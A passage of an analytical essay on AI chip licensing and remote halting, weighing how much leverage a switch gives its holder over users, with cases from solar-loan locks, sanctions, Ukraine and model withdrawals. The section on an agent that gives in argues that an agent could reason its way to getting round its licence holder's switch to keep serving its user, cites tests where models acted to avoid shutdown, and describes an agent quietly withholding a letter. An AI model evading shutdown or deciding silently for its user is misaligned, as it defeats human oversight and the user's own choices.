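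The informed holder would also halt fewer agents. When the uninformed holder demands $1,500 from everyone, half the users refuse, and it must stop their agents or lose credibility. The informed holder demands only what people will accept, so it never has to stop anyone's agent. An outsider counting halts could not tell a system with many threats and no halts from one that nobody abused.

How much chip-level reporting adds depends on whether the licence lets its holder single out individual devices. Aarne and Petrie warn that if every device needed its own licence from the local government, the government would have "substantially more power over individual users", which it could abuse. A region lock gives whoever runs the location servers some say over where people can use chips, but no way to single out one device. With a region lock, the authority could halt Mara's agent only by halting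 her neighbours' too, so she would have good reason to doubt a threat to do that over one complaint.

### An agent that gives in on its user's behalf

The authority might not need to write to Mara. An agent that reads her post and the news could learn that people who complain tend to lose their licences, and take that into account in its work. It could do this without any instinct for survival. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Mara's agent can't file next month's insurance claim if it has stopped running, so serving her well gives it a reason to keep running.

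Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an agent would leave its own off-switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action that has some value *U* for a human, but the robot doesn't know what *U* is. It can do one of the following:

- act immediately without asking, so that the human gets *U*
- switch itself off, so that the human gets 0
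- propose the action and wait, so that the human either allows it and gets *U* or switches the robot off and gets 0

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because a human who knows her own interests will allow the action only when it is good for her. The robot therefore prefers to leave her in control of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. In effect, the robot learns from the human's decision whether it was mistaken.

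The result requires the human's decision to depend on *U*. If she allowed or refused actions by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the robot would do better to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off-switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

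In both papers, the robot serves the person who holds the switch. Mara's agent serves Mara, but the authority holds the switch, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left games with a second human to future work. Part of their reasoning still applies. When the authority refuses a licence, the agent learns something about the authority's interests and very little about Mara's. So it lacks the robot's reason for leaving the switch alone, and would serve her better by getting round it. If the licence check is built into the chip and the agent can't get round it, the agent can still try to avoid giving the authority a reason to refuse.

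Suppose the complaint is worth $1,000 to Mara, but pressing it carries a 50% chance of losing the agent for a month, during which she would have only a mediocre substitute. The agent puts the expected loss at $1,500 and concludes that she would be $500 better off dropping the complaint. She would make the same calculation herself. Nobody has changed the agent's weights or instructions, and it still acts in Mara's interest, but it now chooses what the authority wanted. If steering includes changing an agent's choices, the authority has steered it.

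An agent that adapts in this way would also remove one of the limits on a daily licence. It can reject its own drafts based on what it believes the holder wants, so the holder gets a form of selective refusal without reading anything.

How much this harms Mara depends on what the agent tells her. She can disagree if it explains the risk and recommends dropping the complaint, but if it quietly leaves the letter unsent, it has made the decision for her, and she may not find out for months. For this to happen, the agent must also know what the holder wants, believe that a refusal is likely and have permission to decide such matters alone. If Mara has told it never to abandon a claim without asking, the authority gains much less. In tests where researchers led language models to expect a shutdown, some models acted to avoid it, though results varied with the model and the instructions.

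### The dispute over kill switches

Governments and companies already argue about such powers, mainly as a problem between states. In 2025, after the United States lifted its restrictions on exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, PC Gamer reports. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely.

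Nvidia denies that its chips contain kill switches. Its main public statement on the subject is *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which its chief security officer, David Reber, published in August 2025. Reber points out that Nvidia's processors are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and systems that manage city traffic. He argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers" because anyone who gained control of it could disable all of these. He compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip.

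These arguments are about what happens if the switch falls into the wrong hands, but Reber also makes one that applies even if it never does. He compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides that the owner shouldn't be driving. The owner could object even if the dealer never used the remote and no thief stole it. This objection is close to Pettit's complaint about the kind master.

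Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the matter. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes Nvidia's underlying problem as a lack of trust among overseas customers, which could reduce its market share. By Emerson's equation, customers who merely suspect a switch have some power over Nvidia because it needs their orders, but they can use that power only to the extent that they can buy chips elsewhere. Transformer notes that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei is still far behind its American rivals in quality and scale, but China is expanding its own production.

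A government that fears dependence may therefore refuse chips it could buy. When President Trump said he would allow exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, TRT World reported that analysts doubted the Chinese authorities would let companies buy it. Mara, who cannot build her own chip factory, has no comparable option.

The debate in Washington is about the Chip Security Act, a bill on verifying where exported chips are. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a report that the bill "leaves the door open" to further measures, including remote kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is weaker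 than a ban, because a manufacturer that chose to install a kill switch would not break it.

The group's technical argument is stronger. The group says that software that times a signal can locate a chip to within about 50 miles but cannot slow it or turn it off. It also says that, under the bill, companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

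This answers the charge that a location check is a kill switch, but it doesn't rule out the combination Farrell and Newman describe, because a government that receives a suspicious report can refuse to license the buyer's next shipment. For now, a refused shipment is the more realistic form of the threat, since the halting mechanisms Ansari reviewed still need research. It leaves the buyer's existing chips running, so the buyer has much longer to find a substitute than Mara would have under a daily licence.

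### The same power as law enforcement

Supporters of licensing can accept that it gives the licensing authority power over people and argue that this is sometimes the purpose. Laws often work by making people fear losing something they depend on, such as a driving licence or a permit to run a restaurant. If Mara's neighbour used an agent to defraud pensioners, a court might order the authority to stop licensing his chip until he repaid them, and his dependence on the agent would give him a reason to repay.

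Proposals for regulating AI companies rely on the same mechanism. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that governments allow only companies that accept oversight to accumulate large numbers of the most advanced chips. These companies would have to notify the government before training the largest models, protect the models from theft and share the results of safety tests. Over time, they might also have to submit a structured argument that a training run was acceptably safe. Countries without certified regulation would not be allowed to import such chips.

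This is compellence in Schelling's terms, because companies must act to keep their access. Belfield considers it proportionate because only a few companies can train such models, and each does so only once or twice a year. The conditions also concern what the companies do with the chips, whereas Mara's complaint is not about how she uses hers.

Pettit's theory allows this defence. He objected to arbitrary power and held that a law need not dominate the people it restricts if they have enough control over those who make and apply it. A published rule that applies equally to everyone, with a court that can overturn wrong decisions, would meet much of his objection. Emerson also distinguished power in general from authority, which he described as legitimised power that belongs to a role and is limited by social norms to certain uses.

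A daily chip licence would make it easier for a state to put pressure on someone like Mara, though a defender might say it adds little to the powers states already have. Fining her, freezing her bank account or taking her to court usually requires someone to act against her, and often a judge to approve it. With a daily licence, the authority can stop her agent by doing nothing, and Mara has to persuade someone to restore it while her bills and prescriptions wait.

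A halt is also a crude penalty. If the authority halted Mara's agent to collect an unpaid $150 fine, a month without it would cost her $3,000, even with a mediocre substitute. She would pay the fine, probably even if she had a good case against it, because a month-long appeal would cost her 20 times as much as losing.

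## How well threats to cut people off have worked

The argument that the power to halt an AI agent gives its holder leverage assumes that threats to cut people off tend to work. There are good reasons to doubt this, one of which is that people find substitutes. In the threat model, Mara would concede less as the substitute gets better, until she would concede almost nothing. A user who loses one AI agent can often sign up for another within minutes.

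Halting chips also harms whoever does it. A chip maker that stops a customer's chips loses that customer and alarms the others. A government that does it gives foreign buyers a reason to look for chips that it cannot shut off, so each use weakens its power to do so again.

Halting a chip that many people share also stops bystanders' work, unless the provider moves the work elsewhere, in which case Mara's work continues too. The holder may not know whose work it is stopping, because a licence request doesn't include the user's name, and even a guarantee processor could not identify who benefits from a computation.

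If the doubters are right, we would expect holders to make such threats rarely and mostly without success. The best test would compare people who face a cut-off with similar people who don't. Three economists have run such an experiment with solar panels.

### Loans secured by the lights

Fenix International sells solar panels and batteries to Ugandan households on credit, and can switch a system off remotely if payments stop. Customers who have paid for their system can use it as security for a cash loan to cover school fees. In *Digital Collateral* (2021), Gertler, Green and Wolfram tested how much the remote lock affects repayment. They messaged 27,081 customers, and 3,300 replied that they were interested in a loan.

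The researchers randomly assigned these customers to a control group, which got no offer, or to one of three kinds of loan:

- **Locked.** The lender would switch off the solar system when payments stopped.
- **Unlocked.** The lender would leave the system on.
- **Surprise.** The household accepted a locked loan and then learned that the lock would not apply.

A lock could raise repayment by putting off people who expected not to pay or by making the same people try harder, and the surprise loans separate these two effects. The surprise households had agreed to the lock but never faced it. If they repaid less often than the locked households, the lock had changed people's behaviour. If they repaid more often than the unlocked households, the offer had attracted more reliable borrowers.

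Each loan was for 300,000 Ugandan shillings. The household paid a deposit, had seven free days, and then owed 3,000 shillings (less than a dollar) a day for 100 days. Under a locked loan, the lights went off when the household stopped paying and came back on when it resumed.

After 200 days, 47% of the unlocked households and 66% of the locked ones had repaid in full. A little more than two-thirds of this 19-point gap came from the lock changing borrowers' behaviour, and the rest from differences in who borrowed. This implies that about 53% of the surprise households repaid in full. So without the lock, about 47 of every 100 borrowers would not have repaid in full by then. The lock led about 13 of them, a little over a quarter, to do so, and the other 34 had still not finished paying.

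The total effect is more certain than how much of it came from borrowers' behaviour and how much from who borrowed. On average repayment, the behavioural effect was statistically significant and the effect of who borrowed was not, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the two were equal. Field staff also told some households in the surprise group about their better terms before they had paid their deposits. The lender initially put 16% of all loans on the wrong terms, for 17 days on average, and the estimates correct for this. Reminders don't explain the difference in repayment, since every borrower got the same text messages.

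Other results support the doubters. Only 44% of the households that the call centre reached took the locked loan, compared with 51% for the unlocked one, and the lock put off the households that valued their electricity most. The locked loans also lost 3.7% a month, though the unlocked ones lost 6.9%. The researchers had relaxed the lender's usual checks and offered larger loans than normal. Gertler and colleagues estimated the lock's benefit to the lender at 38 percentage points of annual return in their working paper and 49 in the version they published in 2024.

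The median locked household had no power from its system for 50 of the first 200 days. The lender gains nothing from cutting off the power except pressure on the household to pay. Gertler and colleagues show in a model that a partial lock can leave people better off than a complete one.

The lender in this experiment could cut off one household at a time and restore the service cheaply, much like the authority that licenses Mara's chip. But the households had accepted the lock in return for a loan, and some of those who didn't pay probably couldn't. Mara can always withdraw a complaint, which suggests that people would give in to the authority more often than borrowers repaid the lender. But most borrowers think they owe the money, and people may resist a demand they consider unjust.

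### Cars that won't start

American lenders have fitted more than two million cars with devices that can stop the engine from starting when a borrower falls behind on payments, according to Gertler and colleagues. The evidence on these locks is weaker because it comes mostly from news reports and regulators' cases, which have no comparison group. It shows more about the harm the locks do than about how much they raise repayment.

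In 2014 the *New York Times* described a mother in Las Vegas whose car would not start when she needed to take her feverish daughter to an emergency room. She was three days late with a payment. Mara, who relies on her agent for prescriptions, could also lose the most if it were halted on a single bad day.

Lenders also make mistakes. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the loan servicer USASF Servicing, alleging that it had wrongly disabled borrowers' cars thousands of times, including cars whose owners were not in default.

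Locks have nevertheless spread. PayJoy, a San Francisco firm, has lent against remotely lockable smartphones since 2016, and two of India's largest consumer lenders do the same. Ford has applied for a patent on a system that would disable features such as the air conditioning when a borrower is late with a payment, which is closer to throttling than halting. These lenders lose some customers, as the Ugandan one did, but enough people accept a lock to get credit they could not get otherwise. In Uganda, 15% of the households had been refused a loan in the previous year.

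### Ukraine's week without American intelligence

Ukraine used American intelligence to detect incoming missiles and to aim its own long-range weapons. On 28 February 2025 Presidents Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in front of reporters at the White House. The United States paused military aid on 3 March, and on 5 March CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that it had also paused intelligence sharing.

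On 4 March Zelensky called the White House meeting regrettable and said he was ready to negotiate and to sign an agreement on Ukraine's minerals. On 11 March, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire if Russia did the same. The United States lifted both pauses that day.

This looks like successful compellence, but Ukraine had been ready to sign a minerals agreement before the quarrel. Nobody can separate the effects of the two halts, because Zelensky made his offer on 4 March, after the halt in weapons but before Ratcliffe confirmed the halt in intelligence. Ukraine also gave up little by accepting the ceasefire, which would take effect only if Russia agreed, and Russia didn't.

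The pause also hurt Ukraine militarily. Ukrainian officers told reporters that they had lost targeting data for their operation in Russia's Kursk region, and Russian troops retook the town of Sudzha there within days. But Russia had already been closing in on the Ukrainian supply routes, so the pause was probably only part of the reason Ukraine lost the town.

A later threat achieved less. In November 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had threatened to cut intelligence and weapons unless Ukraine signed a peace framework within days. The draft asked Ukraine to give up territory it still held. Ukraine did not sign it, and American and Ukrainian officials rewrote the plan in Geneva. The United States had threatened Ukraine with similar losses before, but this time complying would have required Ukraine to give up far more.

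Mara's position resembles Ukraine's in March, since both depend on a service that they can't replace in a week and that the holder can restore with one decision. Ukraine also had European allies and the world's attention, and the United States needed Ukraine for a peace deal that Trump badly wanted.

### The International Criminal Court's email

In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's actions against the United States and Israel, including its arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

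Microsoft disputes part of this account. It says it never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but it has also said it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true if Khan lost his account while his colleagues kept theirs. Neither makes clear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him.

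The pressure did not produce the result Washington wanted. In July 2025 the court's judges refused Israel's request to withdraw the warrants. We can learn little about why from the loss of one mailbox, because the sanctions also affected Khan's banking and travel, and he had gone on leave in May for unrelated reasons.

The harm to the supplier, Microsoft, was clearer. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company that the German state set up to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. The doubters had predicted this kind of loss, in which a cut-off aimed at one person leads a whole institution to leave the supplier.

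Mara would find it harder to leave her provider than an email user or a court would. Setting up a new email address takes minutes, and a court has technical staff and friendly governments. Mara's agent has years of detail about her health and finances in its memory, and changing providers would not help if the new one's agents ran on chips under the same licence.

### China stops buying

In April 2025 the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a licence, although Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier American export rules. The United States relented in July, but China then summoned Nvidia over a suspected kill switch and discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

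Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025. In the quarter that ended in October, when American policy allowed the sales, it sold about $50 million. Its chief financial officer blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

Fear of a switch was only one possible reason. Beijing had long wanted to build up its own chip industry, the H20 was weaker than the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere, and the American government was asking for a share of the revenue. The security complaint may have been partly a pretext, but it shows how a supplier can lose sales over a switch that its product may not have.

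China's response to the stronger H200 was more hesitant. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had been told not to admit the chip. Later that month it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for some large companies. Beijing was apparently willing to rely on American chips where they were much better than its own.

The chip trade supports the doubters' point about lost customers, but it takes a buyer as large as China to impose the loss. China has its own chip makers and can tell its companies what to buy, while Mara has neither advantage.

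### What the sanctions record counts

Economic sanctions have the longest record of any cut-off meant to change someone's behaviour. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) examined 204 episodes since the First World War. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on two measures: how far the target met the demand, and how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an episode as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, which requires at least a 3 on both.

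By this measure, sanctions at least partly succeeded in 34% of cases. The rate was 51% when the sender wanted a modest change of policy, such as the release of a prisoner, but 21% when it wanted to stop a military adventure. This fits Ukraine's quick agreement to a conditional ceasefire and its resistance to giving up territory.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Robert Pape (1997) checked the 40 successes that an earlier edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* had found among 115 cases. He accepted only five, or about 4% of the 115. Of the other 35, he judged that force had decided 18, the target had never conceded in eight, six were trade disputes rather than sanctions, and three were unclear.

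Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that Pape set too high a standard by requiring sanctions to achieve major goals without help. The disagreement is partly about what to count. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could replace war, and trade disputes are irrelevant to that question. Trade disputes are more relevant to Mara, because they involve limited demands between parties that expect to keep dealing with each other.

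Both counts also focus on imposed sanctions, so they leave out many threats that worked. Suppose a government threatens 100 countries, 40 give in at once, and 15 of the other 60 give in after it imposes sanctions. Counting only the imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 25%, although the government got its way in 55% of cases.

Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) found that a significant number of American disputes ended before sanctions took effect, with larger concessions on average than when sanctions were imposed. A later dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, lists 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005, including threats that no sanction followed. It can still miss private threats, both those that worked and those that the sender quietly dropped, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than the recorded one.

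States are also better than individuals at withstanding a cut-off. A government can pass the hardship on to its citizens, blame the foreign power and gain support by resisting. Mara would bear the whole loss herself, and most of her neighbours would never hear about it.

### GPT-4o leaves twice

AI companies regularly withdraw models that people use, usually without demanding anything in return. These withdrawals show how much users mind losing a model and whether users can get the company to reverse its decision, but not how often people yield to threats.

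In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the protest that followed through 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence, such as a business built around the model, and about 27% described emotional attachment to it. One user called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business".

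The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who protest in public probably miss a model more than people who don't. The sample therefore shows the kinds of loss users felt but not how common they were. Lai also found that posts about losing the power to choose tended to mention rights, which suggests that some users objected to how OpenAI made the change.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. By Emerson's measure, the users had power over OpenAI because it depended on their subscriptions.

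That power did not last. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered more of the warmth and creativity that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". OpenAI went ahead, though it kept the model available to developers through its API.

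The campaign was larger than the August sample suggests. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted more than 57,000 posts by theme, and roughly 10% were mainly about users' rights and how companies should govern AI. But fewer users would now leave OpenAI over the decision, and the company had better replacements to offer.

The authority that licenses Mara's chip sells her nothing, so she has no subscription to cancel. Even if she found thousands of people in the same position, she would lack the GPT-4o protesters' main source of power.

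### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, according to *Grounded*, the company received an export-control directive from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The government was worried about a way to bypass the model's safeguards.

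Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept running. Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that the company called the weakness minor and said it disagreed with the order but would comply. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

As doubters say, a blunt halt harms bystanders, and this one affected every American customer. The government still issued the order and did not back down for nearly three weeks. The harm fell first on Anthropic and its customers, and whether a halt's side effects deter whoever can order it depends on who bears them.

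The suspension also shows how quickly users can switch. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tracked the pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) of 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. While the model was available, 82.3% of their pull requests listed it as the model used. During the suspension, 0.9% listed it and 74.6% listed Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model still available.

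Hua compared the change in these developers' work with the change among 8,908 others who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. With Fable 5 available, the share of requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher than during the suspension. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect could be zero. The Fable 5 users opened about as many requests each day during the suspension (5.0) as before the model's release (4.8).

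This measure could easily miss a real loss. Before the release, these developers already got 92.7% of their requests merged within a week, so a better model could not have raised the figure much. In a sample of 2,019 requests, authors had merged 95% themselves. The merge rate also doesn't capture differences in quality among merged changes.

The developers also had only three days to get used to Fable 5. After it returned, they named it in only 26.9% of their requests, but that doesn't prove they had stopped wanting it. Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited subscribers to half their weekly allowance until 7 July and then charged separately for it, at twice the price of Opus 4.8.

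Even with these reservations, the study supports the argument about substitutes. Mara's limit of $1,500 assumed a substitute that recovered only half of her $200 daily loss. If the substitute recovered 98%, she would lose $4 a day and would pay at most 0.5 × $4 × 30 = $60 to avoid an even chance of a month without her agent. But the directive removed two models and left the chips running, so users could switch to other models. A lapsed licence would stop every model on Mara's chip, and she would have to find another chip as well as another model.

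VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reports that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who subscribed or upgraded around the release of Claude Fable 5. Some Americans said they were still waiting for refunds, while customers in the European Union had more success because EU law lets them cancel a digital service within 14 days. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, used the suspension to argue for technological sovereignty and pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

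The government asked nothing of the users, but it may have won a concession from Anthropic. *The Law of Stop* (2026) mentions a commitment to protocols for future releases in connection with the model's return. If Anthropic made that commitment to get its model back, the halt gave the government leverage over the company. Outsiders can't easily check this because the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis.

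Anthropic has also refused the government. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. VTC News reports that many saw the label as retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to provide AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that the company sued. Anthropic accepted losing a customer rather than meet that demand, but it complied within hours when an order backed by law threatened its product.

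### Days without an assistant

A threat to halt an agent is only as strong as the loss its user would suffer without the agent. Researchers have begun to measure this loss by studying outages and bans.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared them with the activity of automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain. These traders write small programs that profit from price differences and from the order in which transactions are processed. The blockchain records when they release a program and when it trades.

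On the day of an eight-hour outage at a major AI provider, the number of traders who released a new program fell to 67% of its usual level. It stood at 66% two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use kept trading normally. On Base, a cheaper network connected to Ethereum, trading during outages also stayed within about 3% of its usual level.

The blockchain doesn't show who uses an AI assistant or who switched to another one during an outage. Wu attributes the drop to the outages because the same traders released other kinds of program at the usual rate, and because cloud computing problems at the same time didn't explain it.

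Similarly, if Mara's agent stopped, a direct debit it set up last year would still leave her account on the first of the month, but a new insurance claim would have to wait. She could catch up on much of the delayed work afterwards, as the traders seem to have done, unless a deadline had passed.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 had mixed effects. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting round censorship, such as Tor. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), a later analysis by Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of developers' output, though developers resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced users improved. A blocked website is much easier to get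 round than a halted chip, so these results probably understate what a user would lose if cut off under a chip licence.

Frequent users can feel the loss of AI sharply even when their output is hard to measure. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go four working days without AI language models and keep a diary. Some postponed tasks until the study ended, and others accepted lower standards, such as sending a professor an email in imperfect English. Several avoided asking colleagues for help because they thought it would be a burden, but two who did ask found people more helpful than the AI.

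All ten participants said that using AI had held back their skills. One said she would not have taken part with a coding assignment due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The study was small, most participants were students, and they had volunteered and could stop at any time. They also knew the exact day on which the AI would return. Someone threatened with being cut off doesn't know when access will return, and might give in partly to end the uncertainty.

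These studies looked at people who went without AI for days and who mostly use it as a tool for their own work. None of them included someone whose agent has run their bills, medical paperwork and correspondence for years. Such a person could lose much more from being cut off, because they may no longer know what needs doing.

### When a threat is likely to work

The cases differ in how easily the target could replace what it lost, what the holder wanted, and how closely they resemble Mara's.

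| Case | Substitute | What would end the cut-off | What happened | Resemblance to Mara's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ugandan solar loans | Poor in the short run | Small daily payments | Full repayment rose from 47% to 66% | Strong, except that the borrower agreed to the lock |
| Starter locks | Depends on local transport | The overdue payment | Serious harm in some cases, and no good estimate of the effect on repayment | Strong |
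| Ukraine, March 2025 | Poor within a week | Joining talks and accepting a conditional ceasefire | Ukraine agreed within days | Moderate |
| Criminal Court | Good | Dropping cases at the heart of its work | The court kept the warrants and changed its software | Weak |
| Nvidia's H20 in China | Fair and improving | Nothing, since Washington had relented | China largely stopped buying | Weak |
| GPT-4o | Good for most users | Nothing asked | OpenAI gave way, then retired the model six months later | Weak, since the users were paying customers |
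| Fable 5 | Very good | Nothing asked of the users | Users switched models at once | Weak, since the chips kept running |

Threats worked best when the target couldn't replace the service before the loss began to hurt. Over months or years, substitutes improved and targets moved to them, as the court and China did. Whoever controls a dangerous off switch may therefore gain the most by threatening to use it early, or by making demands small enough that moving isn't worth the trouble.

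How much a threat demanded also mattered. Ukraine accepted a ceasefire that required few concessions but resisted giving up land, and sanctions succeed more often when they aim at modest changes. The authority's demand on Mara is also small, since she can write the one letter it wants in five minutes.

The target also has to believe that complying will end the cut-off. Ugandan borrowers knew that a payment would turn the lights back on, because the system worked that way every day. A chip licence could be as reliable if the authority wanted it to be.

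Finally, the holder must be able to carry out the threat without losing much. The Ugandan lender could lock one house at a time, and the US government left others to bear the losses from the Fable 5 suspension. OpenAI gave way because the people it had upset were also its source of income. An authority that licenses individual chips, and doesn't depend on their owners for money or votes, would lose little by halting one.

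So the doubters are mostly right about an agent that Mara rents in a data centre. The authority could not easily halt only her agent, and she could switch to a provider whose chips it doesn't license. Their case is much weaker if she runs the agent at home on a chip that needs its own daily licence, particularly if every other chip she could buy needs one too. Nobody has yet tried to coerce a person that way, and the Ugandan loans are the closest measured example. Most of the borrowers who would not have paid without the lock on those loans still did not pay with it.

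## Ways to limit what the holder of a switch can demand

Threats to halt an agent are strongest against someone like Mara, whose chip needs its own daily licence and who cannot quickly find another chip. Some licensing proposals would give an authority this kind of power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a central authority that sets computing quotas and approves or denies licence renewals. The authority would consider current risks, the applicant's legal status and compliance with safety rules, and could also act when a chip is linked to "a disallowed actor".

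Other designers have proposed ways to stop dangerous systems while limiting the authority's power to threaten people, but each proposal sacrifices some safety.

### What keeps running after a refusal

A baseline ruleset specifies which computations a chip would still allow after its licence had expired. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights and suggest two kinds of computation it could protect.

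One is any small-scale use. The chip would confirm that it belongs to a small group of chips whose connection to the outside is too slow for the group to be part of a larger one. Aarne and Petrie would set the permitted size at roughly what criminals could get anyway, such as a few consumer chips. Mara's single chip on a home connection should qualify.

The other is a list of permanently allowed workloads. An authority would sign a particular program as safe, such as one model with specified safeguards, and could never withdraw the approval. If authorities signed the most popular models, most chips that only run finished models would not need a licence, and mainly developers would have to apply for one.

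In the threat model, a baseline acts as a substitute that Mara already owns, so the more of her agent's work the baseline preserved, the less the authority could demand. This protection would weaken as the approved model aged.

With a baseline, the authority would lose the power to stop a permitted computation that turned out to be dangerous. People may not discover how a model can be misused until long after its release. It would also be hard to make owners update the baseline, so a loophole in it could be permanent. The limit on size would become less effective as better methods let small machines do what once took large ones. Petrie and colleagues are willing to allow small-scale computing because a determined criminal can practically always find some unrestricted chips. They consider a baseline technically very challenging, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that early versions could include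 one.

A graded throttle would also leave users with a slower agent instead of none. Ma and colleagues argue that shutting down a whole chip is too drastic, because some threats don't require it and it disrupts other work on the same system. But a mild penalty is easier to impose. An official who would hesitate to cut off a sick woman's agent might be willing to slow it by a fifth.

### Longer licences

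A longer licence gives the authority fewer chances to refuse renewal and the user more time to prepare. With a daily licence, the authority can stop Mara's agent within a day of deciding to. With a 90-day licence, it would wait 45 days on average, which Mara could use to appeal or find another chip. It would also have only about four renewals a year to refuse, instead of 365.

In Petrie's main design, the usage allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a 90-day licence would protect Mara only until the next power cut. To protect her for longer, the chip would have to store the remaining allowance in memory that its owner could not alter.

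Short licences are safer, because a dangerous system would get the same 45 days as Mara. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first rule updates might expire after about a month, so that engineers could fix bugs quickly, and that later ones could last longer. In *flexHEG*, a talk about the guarantee-processor design he conceived, Dalrymple (2025) says that authorities should perhaps be able to change the rules every ten minutes to respond to an AI catastrophe.

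### Making it hard to single anyone out

An authority that can only make rules for everyone has much less power over Mara than one that can refuse her licence, but general rules can still be aimed at particular people. Aarne and Petrie warn that a group of states with enough votes could throttle a type of chip or model used mainly by one rival. Similarly, a rule against agents writing to the complaints office would burden only people who complain.

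General rules give up some safety because a chip can apply them only to facts it can check. If police learn from a witness that a company is using its agents for fraud, no rule on the chip will pick out that company, but the issuer of a discretionary licence could.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes an extreme version of equal treatment in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI chips would stop unless they received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would work on every chip, so there would be no practical way to license one without licensing all the others. Buterin wants governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

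Under this scheme, nobody could threaten Mara's agent alone, but the bodies also could not stop one criminal alone. Mara's home computer would be exempt anyway, and Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices. The scheme could not use the random numbers in Petrie's design, because a signature on one chip's number is useless to another chip. The bodies would have to sign something common to all chips, such as the date, and each chip would need a clock its owner could not turn back.

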